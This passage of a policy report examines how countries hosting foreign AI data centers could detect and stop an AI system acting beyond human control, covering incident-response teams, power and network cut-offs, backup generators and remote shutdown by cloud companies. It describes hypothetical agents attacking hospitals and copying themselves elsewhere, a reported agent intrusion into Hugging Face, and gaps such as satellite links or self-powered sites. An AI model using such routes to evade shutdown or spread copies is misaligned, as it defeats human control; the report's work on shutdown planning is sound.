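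Immigration services returned within days, after officials moved them to Amazon's cloud, but other institutions waited weeks. On July 3 the attackers apologized and released a decryption key for free, so part of the recovery depended on their goodwill. Semuel Pangerapan, the ministry's director general responsible for the center, resigned the next day.

BSSN's analysts identified the ransomware in the Surabaya case within days, so the case is little evidence of weak technical skill. But the communications ministry was responsible for the center, a unit of the state telecom company Telkom ran it, and each institution decided whether to back up its data. BSSN had not been able to make any of them do so. If a national agency can't get ministries to keep backups in a government data center, it probably can't get quick cooperation from a reluctant foreign tenant in Batam.

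Kenya faced a simpler attack in late July 2023. A group called Anonymous Sudan flooded eCitizen, the portal for more than 5,000 government services, with so much traffic that legitimate users couldn't get through. Passport applications, electronic visas, rail bookings and some mobile payments failed on and off for several days. The government let visitors get visas on arrival while the visa site was down, and said nobody had stolen data. Restoring service meant filtering the traffic, because the attackers had not damaged the servers.

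For countries that host data centers, the seizure of the attacking servers is more relevant than the eCitizen outage. In March 2024, about eight months after the attack, the FBI used court warrants to seize the servers that launched and controlled Anonymous Sudan's attacks. US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers that October. Kenya's teams could defend eCitizen from their end, but someone else had to shut down the attacking servers, and that took far longer.

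Costa Rica's emergency was the worst of the three. In April 2022 the ransomware group Conti broke into the finance ministry and then other public bodies, 27 in all by the government's count. The group first demanded $10 million and later $20 million. The government refused to pay, and the ministry's tax and customs systems stayed offline until June, which forced importers to use paper forms. On May 8, his first day in office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency.

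The declaration let Costa Rica spend money and hire help faster. It couldn't supply trained responders, so much of the technical support came from the United States, Spain and private companies. On May 31 a second group, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the country's public hospitals. The fund told staff to switch off their computers. It could do this within hours because it owned the machines, but the shutdown led to tens of thousands of missed or rescheduled appointments. Restoring the fund's digital medical records took months.

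In March 2025, an attack on Malaysia Airports took down flight displays at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, and staff wrote departures on a whiteboard. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he had rejected a $10 million ransom demand almost immediately. Malaysia Airports and NACSA announced that operations had continued normally, despite the disruption passengers saw. NACSA worked with a major company in this case, but the company wanted help and the state holds a large stake in it.

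Brazil had a closer parallel to a shutdown in July 2025. Thieves took at least 541 million reais (about $100 million) using an employee's login at C&M Software, a private company that connects smaller banks to the national payment system. The central bank ordered C&M to cut its clients' connections and allowed a partial restart about a day later. The order worked because the central bank controls access to the payment system, whereas neither of Brazil's CSIRTs has comparable control over an AI data center.

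Rich governments can fail in the same way as Indonesia's. A fire at a state data center in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 took hundreds of government services offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup.

### Why a private foreign campus is different

In Surabaya, San José and Nairobi, the public noticed the failure at once. Queues formed, customs processing stopped, and citizens complained to the government that ran the service. If an AI agent attacked German hospitals from a data center in Johor, the data center would look normal and no queues would form nearby. The people with the strongest reason to complain would live under another government.

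A campus run by a large American cloud company probably has better defenses than most ministries. It also has its own security staff, backups in several locations and a better chance of recovering from ransomware without help. The three state cases would therefore be a poor guide to how well such a campus protects itself. They are more relevant to the response outside it, where officials have to agree on who is in charge, find skilled people at night and explain a disruption to the public.

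A CSIRT usually aims to get the victim's systems running again. In an AI emergency, it may instead need to persuade a company to take working servers offline and keep them there while customers complain. None of these incidents tested this, except perhaps through the central bank's order to C&M, which lasted about a day.

### How news of an AI emergency would arrive

A team can't respond to an event it hasn't heard about. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether outsiders could use open-source intelligence (publicly available information) to spot an AI system operating beyond human control. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 practitioners and identified 12 observable traces, such as odd network connections and chat transcripts that users post online. They concluded that this monitoring is worth building, but that on its own it can't detect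 loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

The most revealing evidence is held privately, in records of a model's activity and in cloud companies' internal logs of requests from customers' software. Bollinger and colleagues write that an agent a company runs in its own cloud account is "almost entirely opaque" to outsiders. Some model providers let business customers turn off all logging of inputs and outputs, and then even a court order would produce little.

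What an outsider could see depends on where the AI model runs:

- If the agent calls a model at a large AI company, each step of its reasoning sends a request over the internet. The company can log the requests, and a network operator can see where they go.
- If a vendor builds the agent into software that it sells to many businesses, only the vendor can compare the agent's behavior across customers.
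- If the agent and its model run entirely on local machines, almost nothing is visible from outside.

Several interviewees thought the best approach was to monitor traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. One called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". It would fail for a stolen model in the Malaysian building, because the model would run on the thief's own chips and the agent would never have to call an outside company. One interviewee put the minimum for a frontier-level system at eight to 16 GPUs, which might fit in a single rack.

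Automated alarms may not help much either. A security engineer told the researchers that years of trying to flag abnormal server behavior automatically had "never really succeeded", and that human-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better. National CSIRTs already exchange such descriptions every day, but none will exist for the first incident of a new kind.

Another interviewee, a software engineer, was less worried. The engineer argued that agents use the same devices and channels as people, so defenders should treat a harmful agent like a human attacker and look at what it does. If that is right, CSIRTs need little new equipment, because a break-in at a hospital looks much the same whoever is behind it. The advice makes sense for the first hour, but whether the attacker is a person or an AI system matters a great deal later, because arresting a person may end an attack, while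 an AI system can leave copies of itself running.

A host state would most plausibly learn of an AI emergency through a phone call or an email from a victim, an AI developer, a cloud company or a foreign government. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were mostly ordinary production problems, so the share could be different for a runaway agent. The finding still suggests that even companies with full access to the logs rely on people to notice some failures.

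Evidence of an incident may also be split among several organizations, because partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of apps built on a model each see part of it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face saw the intrusion and OpenAI had the means to recognize its own agents, but connecting the intrusion to those agents took four days. A national team working between them would have had less information than either company.

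Public databases of AI incidents accept reports from anyone, but Bollinger and colleagues point out that no government or company has committed to investigating those reports. When an agent runs on local machines, a report from someone who dealt with it may be the only outside evidence of an incident.

Data-center employees could be another source of information. A technician might notice that a tenant's servers were making strange connections, or that a supposedly idle hall was running hot. Kenya's 2024 regulations provide for anonymous reports of cyber threats and protect people from losing their jobs over reports made in the public interest. A worried technician could already use these provisions, although they were not written with AI in mind.

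Host states have a legal right to ask for logs, which outside researchers lack. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of detecting an AI system that is copying itself across servers as low from public sources and high with a regulator's access. NACSA and ANCI can both demand information, and ANCI's power expressly covers network activity logs. ANCI must give its reasons and say exactly what it wants, but Chile's law doesn't treat IP addresses as personal data, so they can stay in the logs it receives. These powers yield usable evidence only after somebody has told the team which company to ask. A foreign cloud company might also keep the logs in another country and argue that its local subsidiary can't reach them.

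One expert thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it. That is probably right for routine monitoring, where sharing brings a company costs and publicity risks but no obvious benefit. It may be too pessimistic for an emergency, when a cloud company has its own reasons to cooperate.

### AI in mandates, drills and contact networks

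None of the five national teams appears to have a mandate that names AI incidents. The laws define an incident by its effects on computers and data, regardless of whether a person or a program caused them, so this omission matters less when an AI system carries out a cyberattack than when an incident has no victim yet. If a developer warned Malaysia that somebody was running its stolen model in Johor, an analyst at MyCERT might reasonably wonder whether this was a cybersecurity incident, a theft for the police or a trade matter.

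None of the five seems to have held a public drill in which an AI system was out of control. The closest is probably the 2024 edition of an annual exercise that Singapore organizes for Southeast Asian response teams, in which Malaysia's and Indonesia's teams normally take part. Its theme was AI-enabled cyberattacks. In that scenario people use AI as a tool, so teams respond much as they would to any other attack.

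Chile held its first national cybersecurity exercise on October 29, 2026, as its law requires each year. It was an online "capture the flag" contest with 12 technical challenges, according to ANCI's *Más de 600 personas de todo Chile compitieron*. Of 1,047 people with valid registrations, 636 took part in about 400 teams, and 21 teams solved every challenge. The format is a good way to find talented people, including students. It doesn't test whether ANCI can reach a data center's manager at night, or whether the judge on call understands what a GPU cluster is.

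Other host states run exercises that involve institutions more directly. Malaysia has held a national drill called X-Maya since 2008, and Brazil's military has run Guardião Cibernético since 2018 with companies from sectors such as energy and finance. In Kenya, owners of designated infrastructure must take part in drills with the national committee. Any of these exercises could include an AI scenario without a new law. The scenario would need a foreign caller, a tenant who denies everything and an operator with other customers to protect, because ordinary drills leave these out.

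The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and foreign partners in 2024, then published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. Participants talked through a scenario, which costs little compared with a technical simulation. Both exercises dealt mainly with attacks on AI systems, and neither appears to have included closing a data center.

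The five countries' incident-response teams are strongest at international contact. A German analyst with a list of Malaysian IP addresses, for example, would have little trouble finding the right team to contact. All five countries have at least one team in FIRST, a global association that helps incident-response teams verify and reach one another, and regional groups do similar work in Asia, Africa and the Americas. Since 2024 the United Nations has also kept a directory of technical and diplomatic contacts for serious cyber incidents, and it sends test messages to see who replies. For police matters, Chile and Brazil belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members must have a contact point available around the clock to help preserve evidence.

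These networks carry messages between teams but don't add to what a team can do at home. They are also built for cybersecurity staff, who may not know anyone at an AI developer. Members of the international network of AI safety institutes do work with developers, and they test models. Kenya was a founding member in 2024 and is the only one of the five host states in it. So far the network has done research and joint testing, and it has no emergency hotline. Bollinger and colleagues propose an independent international monitoring body that would use such institutes to reach companies' private data. Until something like it exists, Kenya could at least put its representative in the institute network in touch with the duty officer at KE-CIRT/CC, so that a developer's warning to the institutes also reaches the response team.

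## Cutting off electricity and network connections

When a utility disconnects a large data center from the grid, the computers inside normally keep running, often for about two days. These sites have backup equipment for power failures, and it works the same way when a government orders the disconnection. To stop the computing sooner, the operator has to switch off the servers, or someone has to go to the site and stop the generators.

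### What happens after the utility disconnects a site

1. The utility opens the circuit breakers that feed the campus. A large site often has two or more feeds, and the utility has to open all of them.
2. Batteries take over immediately. They are part of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and only need to last until the generators are running, as NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) explains. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.
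3. Diesel generators start automatically, often within 10 to 20 seconds. A common US standard for emergency units requires them to carry the full load within a minute, according to the textbook chapter *Diesel Generators*.
4. Computing continues until the fuel runs out or someone stops the generators.

Data centers in Virginia went through the first three steps on July 22, 2026, without an order. A power line failed at 7:56 a.m., and data centers using about 3,800 megawatts left the grid and switched to backup power, according to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. That is nearly three times as much power as all of Malaysia's data centers were using a month later.

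In a similar event in July 2024, about 1,260 megawatts of data centers stayed off the grid for hours. NERC found that many of them had control systems that switch to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute, then wait for staff to reconnect the site. Each disturbance had lasted less than a tenth of a second. Running for hours without the grid is normal for such sites.

### How long the diesel lasts at a 100-megawatt campus

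Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) gives the company's on-site supply as enough fuel for up to 48 hours. A diesel generator burns 250 to 300 liters for each megawatt-hour of electricity, according to *Diesel Generators*. A campus drawing 100 megawatts would therefore need:

100 MW × 48 hours × 250 to 300 liters per MWh = 1.2 to 1.44 million liters

The chapter's example of a 100-megawatt data center has 50 generators of 2 megawatts each, so each would need 24,000 to 29,000 liters of fuel. Microsoft gives every generator its own tank, so officials can't stop the fuel by closing one valve. Some sites have more generators, such as an Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, which has 93, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*.

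At the 58.5% of contracted power that Malaysian data centers were using in August 2026, the same fuel would last longer, about 80 hours. If generators could share fuel, an operator could keep a single 18-megawatt tenant running for about 11 days by shutting down all the others. Running a stolen AI model on 16 chips would take only about 20 kilowatts, which a small generator could supply with roughly 6 liters of diesel an hour.

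Fuel deliveries could extend all of these times. *The Fuel Equation Behind Data Center Reliability*, by the American fuel supplier Mansfield Energy, estimates that Northern Virginia's 4,140 megawatts of data centers would need 40 fuel trucks an hour if the grid failed. At that rate, a 100-megawatt campus would need about one an hour. Police could easily turn away one truck an hour at the gate, but this would have no effect until the tanks were nearly empty.

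A government also cannot count on the generators breaking down. About 1% of well-maintained units fail to start, according to *Diesel Generators*, and operators install spares. The chapter uses an average of 10,000 hours between failures for generators in continuous use. At that rate, the chance that any of the 50 would fail in 48 hours is only about 21%.

Officials should usually cut a data center's network connection before its grid power. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transmit a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. If officials disconnect only the grid and the data center runs on backup power for two days, an AI system or the person controlling it would have time to send out more than 200 copies of the model.

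### Stopping the generators on site

A cooperative operator could shut down an entire data center from its control room. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how states could enforce AI agreements, considers complete shutdown reliable because the operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. This argument applies to data centers already under an inspection regime. A utility controls only the grid supply, so it has no single point from which to cut power to every chip.

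If the operator refuses or nobody answers, the government needs electricians at the site. They would have to lock off the generators, which start automatically when grid power fails, before the utility opens its breakers. The batteries would then run down within minutes. A few electricians could probably lock off 50 generators in about an hour if they knew the layout and the guards let them in.

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, 2026, during Iranian attacks on the United Arab Emirates, objects struck an Amazon data center in the country and started a fire. The fire department shut off power to the building and its generators, according to an Amazon statement in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. At 9:41 p.m., Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on, Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident,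 services impacted* reports. The authorities eventually cut power to two clusters of Amazon facilities, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by ‘objects’* (2026).

The Amazon fire is the best precedent for a forced stop at a lawful, foreign-owned site. Local officials entered, cut both sources of power and kept them off, and Amazon waited for their permission to restart. An operator is unlikely to dispute firefighters' orders during a fire, but in an AI emergency with no visible damage at the site, it might want to see evidence or call its lawyers first.

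The case also suggests that local firefighters could carry out a stop. Microsoft maintains fire response plans with the fire departments near its data centers, so firefighters there may already know how to shut off a site's power. A government could ask the departments to include an AI emergency in those plans.

### Campuses that make their own electricity

A utility cannot cut power to a campus that generates all its own, like the one a Greek company has proposed for Mombasa. Whether anyone else can depends on the energy source. If the campus burns gas from a pipeline, the gas company can close a valve. The turbines would stop soon afterward, though diesel generators might then take over. If the campus runs on solar panels and batteries, nobody outside it can cut the supply. At a geothermal project like the stalled one at Olkaria, whoever ran the power station might be able to cut the supply.

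A small self-powered site could also be hard to find. It might not appear in the utility's records, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centers above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A government could deal with both problems when it issues the building permit, by recording the site and requiring a disconnection switch that officials can reach.

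On February 5, 2025, Thailand stopped supplying electricity at five points on its border with Myanmar, where criminal groups run large online-scam centers in guarded compounds. The lights stayed on in the town of Shwe Kokko that night because the scam centers had started generators, according to RFA's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). The Nation's *Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* (2025) reports that electricity consumption there fell by 40%.

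Thailand's interior minister had anticipated that the compounds might generate their own electricity, and the government also cut internet and fuel supplies, according to VOA (2025). Frontier Myanmar's *Final crackdown* reports that Thailand banned exports of 11 products to the area, including batteries and generators. RNZ (2025) names the satellite service Starlink as a possible replacement for the lost internet connections.

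Thailand couldn't send anyone into the compounds because they were in Myanmar, in an area largely outside the government's control. Malaysia or Kenya, however, could send police to a data center on its own territory. Thailand's situation is closer to that of a host state that has the right to disconnect a campus but not to enter it, for example because it has granted the site some form of immunity.

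### Illegal cryptocurrency mines

Malaysia has far more practice at closing small computing sites than large ones. Between 2022 and May 2026 the authorities raided illegal cryptocurrency mines 3,049 times, nearly twice a day, and seized 75,578 machines, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The mines had stolen electricity by bypassing meters or tapping power lines, and the police worked with the national utility to close them. The police arrested 629 people, the deputy home minister said in The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026).

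Most of these mines were tiny, and raids turned up about 25 machines on average. In July 2026, police in Johor arrested three men and seized 71 machines at four premises, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). A common mining machine draws about 3.25 kilowatts. Even if all 75,578 machines had been that powerful, they would have drawn about 245 megawatts, and DayOne's Nusajaya campus is nearly twice that size.

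Paraguay's cases are similar. In October 2026 the state utility, ANDE, and prosecutors seized 18 machines from a cryptocurrency mine in Ciudad del Este that had a tampered meter (Bogarín, 2026, *ANDE interviene conexión irregular que abastecía a criptomineros en Ciudad del Este*). A month later they took 41 machines from two properties in nearby Hernandarias, where ANDE put its loss at about 380 million guaraníes, or very roughly $55,000 (Bogarín, 2026, *Criptominería*).

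These raids show that a utility and the police can work together routinely, and that they can seize equipment as well as cut its power. That experience is useful, especially for finding a few racks in an ordinary building. But the electricity theft gave officials both a clue and a legal reason to act. A lawful AI campus pays for its electricity, so the utility's checks for theft would find nothing. The campus also has generators, guards and a supply contract it can enforce in court. Officials may also need to act faster than they did in Johor, where the mine had operated for about a month before the arrests.

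In September 2019, German police raided CyberBunker, a guarded data center in a former military bunker, whose operators hosted criminal marketplaces. More than 600 officers took part, after an investigation of almost five years, and they seized about 400 servers. An ordinary foreign operator in Johor would probably let police in, so a raid on that scale shouldn't be necessary. Authorities would find it harder to decide quickly whether the evidence was strong enough to act on.

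Paraguay's lawful miners provide a more useful model. They and the country's AI data centers have special contracts with ANDE that require them to reduce demand at peak hours to leave power for homes and industry, according to *Grandes consumidores de energía piden reglas claras hasta 2037* (Bogarín, 2026). ANDE had set December 31, 2027, as the final end date, and the companies want ten more years. ANDE could use the renewal to add a condition for emergencies. The condition would have to require sites to stop computing, because reducing grid power stops a mine that has no backup, but an AI data center might start its generators.

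A utility has the most leverage over a data center before it opens. In late 2025, two finished data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility couldn't yet supply enough power. A host state could deliberately withhold power in the same way, refusing to connect a new campus until its operator had demonstrated a full shutdown, including the generators.

### Cutting the network

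Cutting a data center's network connections immediately stops an attack on outsiders, even though every server keeps running. It also prevents an AI system from copying itself to other sites, as long as no connection remains.

Fiber-optic cables usually enter a large data center by at least two separate routes, so that a construction crew can't cut them all by accident. Telecom carriers connect to tenants in a "meet-me room". A small site might have two or three carriers, while a popular co-location building might have dozens. Cloud companies may also own or lease fiber that runs directly to their other data centers, and a tenant in Johor might have a private line to Singapore. The operator knows which cables enter the building, but a regulator may have only a list of licensed carriers.

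The most precise method is for the operator to unplug one tenant's cables in the meet-me room, which might take a technician a few minutes and leaves other tenants connected. If the operator refuses, the government can turn to the carriers, because communications ministers and regulators usually have clearer powers over licensed carriers than over a landlord. Carriers can disable their connections remotely or block traffic to and from the tenant's IP addresses, although blocking those addresses might not affect a private line.

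Colgan and colleagues warned that a network block fails if authorities miss a single path. The easiest one to miss may be a backup link. Operators often install a mobile modem so staff can reach equipment when the main network is down, and a tenant could put a satellite terminal on the roof. At 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a consumer satellite link, sending a one-terabyte model would take more than four days. But sending instructions to servers the attacker had already hacked would need hardly any capacity, so a satellite link could still keep an attack going.

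An AI system isolated from outside networks could still continue training, run software, delete logs or attack other machines on the building's internal network. It could also resume its earlier activity as soon as someone restored the connection. However, isolation would preserve the servers' working memory, where investigators might find evidence that a power cut would erase. Isolation might also prevent the owner from shutting the system down remotely.

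### Internet shutdowns in Indonesia and Kenya

Governments have much more experience cutting off people's internet access than cutting off data centers. Indonesia's 2019 shutdown of mobile data covered 42 cities and regencies in Papua and West Papua. The few mobile carriers that serve most of the population complied. The government began restoring service after about two weeks, though it stayed off in six areas for up to a week longer.

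Kenya's internet traffic dropped sharply on June 25, 2024, as protesters entered parliament. The communications regulator had said the day before that it would not shut down the internet. Carriers blamed faults in undersea cables, but critics suspected a deliberate shutdown. In May 2025 the High Court temporarily barred the government from interfering with internet access while it heard a challenge from civil society groups.

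The Papua case shows that a government can make carriers disconnect a whole region, but it is weak evidence that the government could isolate one building. A mobile shutdown in Johor would leave millions of people without data on their phones, while a data center there would stay online through its fiber. To isolate the data center, officials would need to know which carriers and cables serve it. They could find this out in advance by asking the operator.

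Given how governments have used broad shutdowns, an order that names one tenant, one building and an end date would be much easier to defend in court.

### Harm to hospitals, banks and other users

Shutting down a shared data center can hurt people who have nothing to do with the emergency. Microsoft lists transport systems, healthcare and first responders among the users of its cloud. In October 2023, a cooling fault at an Equinix data center in Singapore disrupted DBS and Citibank for hours, and about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals failed. Both banks had backup data centers, but technical problems kept them from fully switching over.

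Cutting electricity to a wider area does even more harm. Thailand's power cut to the Myanmar town of Tachileik affected about 7,500 households, 45 schools and five hospitals, according to The Phuket News. A host state should be able to cut power to a large campus without cutting off its neighbors, because a large campus usually has its own connection to the grid, but a few racks in an office building may share a supply with others nearby.

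A sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid. In July 2026, data centers in Virginia dropped off the PJM grid, removing about 3.8% of its total load. Voltage and frequency jumped, and operators needed nine minutes to bring the system back within its limits. A 100-megawatt campus would account for a similar share of Kenya's peak demand, and Kenya's grid has had several nationwide blackouts since 2023. The utility would do better to reduce the supply to such a campus in stages. Kenya's existing data centers are too small for a sudden disconnection to matter much.

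| Action | Who does it | Other users affected | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug one tenant's network cables | Operator | That tenant's other customers | All servers |
| Disable every network link to the site | Each carrier | Everyone who uses the site | All servers |
| Switch off one tenant's servers | Operator | That tenant's other customers | The rest of the site |
| Disconnect the grid | Utility | Probably nobody until the fuel runs out | All servers, for about two days |
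| Lock off the generators, then disconnect the grid | People on site, with the utility | Everyone who uses the site | Nothing, once the batteries are empty |

When the evidence is weak, unplugging one tenant's network cables is usually the best first step. A technician can reconnect them in minutes if the alarm is false, whereas suddenly cutting power to a large campus can damage data, and restarting it can take many hours. If the tenant is a cloud company with a hospital among its customers, unplugging its cables could still do serious harm, so officials should first ask the company to isolate a single account.

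Strong evidence of an attack on many hospitals would justify much more disruption from cutting off a data center. A bank that can't process payments for a day can recover most of its losses, but deaths in a hospital are irreversible. The decision is hardest when some hospitals are under attack and others depend on the site that would be cut off. Officials can't weigh the harm of a shutdown at night unless somebody has already listed the essential services that depend on each site and checked that their backups work elsewhere.

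### Unplugging only the AI servers, and checking that they are off

A government might be able to spare other users by switching off only the AI hardware. Scher and Thiergart consider this option and a full shutdown in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a survey of ways for countries to check one another's compliance with an AI treaty. They rate cutting a whole data center's main and backup power as highly feasible within a year. Their main objection is that this would harm important non-AI computing in the same building, so they recommend against housing it with AI hardware.

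Scher and Thiergart gave the high rating for a case in which the operator wants to prove its chips are off. The rating suggests that the technology would not be the obstacle in an emergency, but it doesn't show how easily a host state could force an unwilling operator to comply, because the study leaves out enforcement.

One suggested way to confirm that a whole site is off is to measure its power draw, combined with knowledge of its backup generators, and possibly to use thermal imaging. The generators matter because a grid meter would read zero while the campus ran on diesel. A host state could also listen for whether the generators are running.

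If only the AI servers are shut off, this is harder to verify from outside. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras or physical inspections. They also propose measuring power and cooling if AI servers need noticeably more of either than the other machines. At a 100-megawatt campus, the loss of an 18-megawatt tenant would be obvious on the meter. A rack drawing 20 kilowatts is 0.02% of the total, far less than the normal variation, so someone would have to look at the rack itself. The simplest proof in their paper is to take the chips out of the server racks and stack them on a table.

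Another proposal is a partial measure that would restrict data flow between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Operators could still use the chips to run models that answer users' questions, but could not efficiently use them for a large training run. This might suit a treaty that limits training, but it would do little about an AI agent that is already attacking hospitals, because running a trained model needs few chips and sends out little data.

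The site then has to stay off. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require countries to power off AI hardware when inspectors couldn't be sure what it was doing. It would also require continual checks, by inspectors or other approved methods, that the hardware remained off. A host state could post an officer at the hall and seal the racks. Switching servers off leaves the model's files on their disks, so investigators would need to remove or secure the disks before returning the hall to its tenant.

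### Copies in other countries

A successful shutdown in Malaysia might not end the emergency. The same model could be running in another country, or somebody might have kept a backup of its files. Cutting the power or the network in Johor could also cause the same workload to start up somewhere else within minutes, because companies often set up their cloud software to restart important services in another region when one data center stops responding.

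A local shutdown can still be worthwhile even if a copy survives elsewhere. If the original was using 10,000 chips, a copy on a single rack could do far less at once, and the attack might pause long enough for hospitals to disconnect vulnerable systems. But the host state would need to warn other governments beforehand, if possible, and ask the cloud company to suspend the account in every region at the same time.

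## Acting through foreign owners, cloud companies and chip suppliers

A cloud company can switch off its servers in Johor from an office in Seattle or Hangzhou, without a warrant, an electrician or help from the Malaysian government. In many AI emergencies, this would be the fastest way to stop the computing, and it would not disrupt the building's other users. But it works only if the company still controls its machines and is either willing to act or can be forced to by its home government.

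### What each company can do from abroad

The cloud company has the most precise control, because its software starts and stops every customer's servers. It can suspend one account, cancel its passwords and shut down everything it is running in all countries, probably within minutes of deciding to. The company can do this whether it owns the building or rents a hall in it.

A tenant that owns its servers can usually turn them off remotely too. Most modern servers contain a small separate computer that lets staff cut the power even when the main system has stopped responding. An AI system that broke into the tenant's management network could use the same feature to turn the machines back on, or change the passwords and lock the staff out.

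The operator of a co-location building normally can't log in to its tenants' servers, but it controls their electricity. Its head office can tell technicians on site to cut power to a hall by opening the breakers, and at some sites engineers can open them remotely. The operator would be cutting off a paying customer whose software it can't see, so its lawyers would probably want a written request from a government first.

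A chip supplier can do the least. It can stop selling, refuse repairs and withhold software updates, but the chips it has already sold keep running. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Megaspeed's Malaysian unit was still leasing 18 megawatts in Johor 17 months later.

Suppliers could build more remote control into their products. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and found when it reached Chechnya that someone had locked it remotely. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and should not have one, because hackers could exploit it. This objection is serious because anyone who stole the shutdown codes could turn off hospitals' computers as well as dangerous ones.

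All these remote methods need a working connection, so officials should call the company before cutting a site's fiber, unless the attack is so serious that they can't wait even a few minutes.

### When companies have withdrawn service

No cloud company is publicly known to have remotely stopped a runaway AI system in one of the host states. Companies have withdrawn service for other reasons, at widely varying speeds.

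In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its cloud account over posts that encouraged violence. Parler was fully back online about five weeks later, using other hosting companies. An AI system's owner could also move to another host, and much faster if they had already copied the files.

Microsoft took longer to act against a customer in Israel's defense ministry. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services, but the unit had reportedly already moved the data elsewhere. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Even a cloud company that takes an accusation seriously may therefore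 be slow to confirm how a customer is using its servers.

In October 2025, eight months after Thailand cut off electricity to the scam centers in Myanmar, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink satellite terminals near suspected centers there.

A company can also cut off a customer against the wishes of the country where the customer operates. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest refineries and is partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara four days earlier. India does not recognize EU sanctions, and Nayara sued in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off.

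In each of these cases the company knew which customer it wanted to cut off. The delays came from deciding whether to act, so a company with clear evidence of an attack on hospitals would probably move faster. The cases are less useful for predicting the response to an emergency in which nobody knows whose account is responsible.

### The study of 775 data centers

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a foreign government could reach a data center through the company that runs it. The paper covers 775 projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

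In the second and third quarters of 2024, the researchers searched for "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies, in 193 countries. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any, and when it found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and did not copy from the AI summaries. They then recorded 26 variables for each project, including the operator's nationality.

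| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies run relatively few of the projects, but theirs tend to be the expensive ones. Excluding projects inside China lowers Chinese companies' share of investment from 5% to 1%. Richardson and colleagues put foreign operators' share of investment at about 53%, but that figure includes Chinese companies' projects in China. Without those projects, it would be about 49%.

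Of the countries with identified American or Chinese operators, 26 had only US companies and eight had only Chinese companies. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. In Kenya and Chile, the US companies accounted for more of the investment. Neither the US nor the Chinese government could reach every large operator in those two countries through its own companies, so a Kenyan or Chilean official might have to contact both governments.

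The paper also estimates that the US government could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. It takes a market-research figure of 54% for the share of capacity located in the United States and adds 48% of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The researchers call the estimate very rough. They used investment as a proxy for computing capacity, although land, labor and equipment costs vary by country. Many projects had no published investment figure. The total also includes planned sites, some of which will never open. Delays, cancellations or other setbacks were reported for 30% of Malaysian projects and 16% of Kenyan ones, compared with 12% of projects in the whole dataset.

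The search wording may also have skewed the sample, since searching for "sovereign" projects seems likely to turn up more state-backed supercomputers and fewer ordinary commercial data centers like those in Johor. Data collection ended in 2024, before most of Johor's growth.

The 53% of projects with no identified operator are hard to interpret. Planned sites often have no announced operator, and the host government may know a name that researchers couldn't find. The unidentified operators may also differ from the known ones, because big American cloud companies usually announce their projects and small local firms may not. If the two groups were alike, US companies would run about 75% of the investment instead of 48%.

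The study also counts a company as an operator if it either runs the building or provides cloud services there. The difference matters in a shutdown because an American cloud company renting a hall can stop its own customers' servers, but not those of the tenant next door.

An owner's nationality can be ambiguous. DayOne is based in Singapore, but it began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS, which gave up control of it at the end of 2024. A researcher could have classified the same Johor campus as Chinese before that change and Singaporean after it.

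### Newer counts

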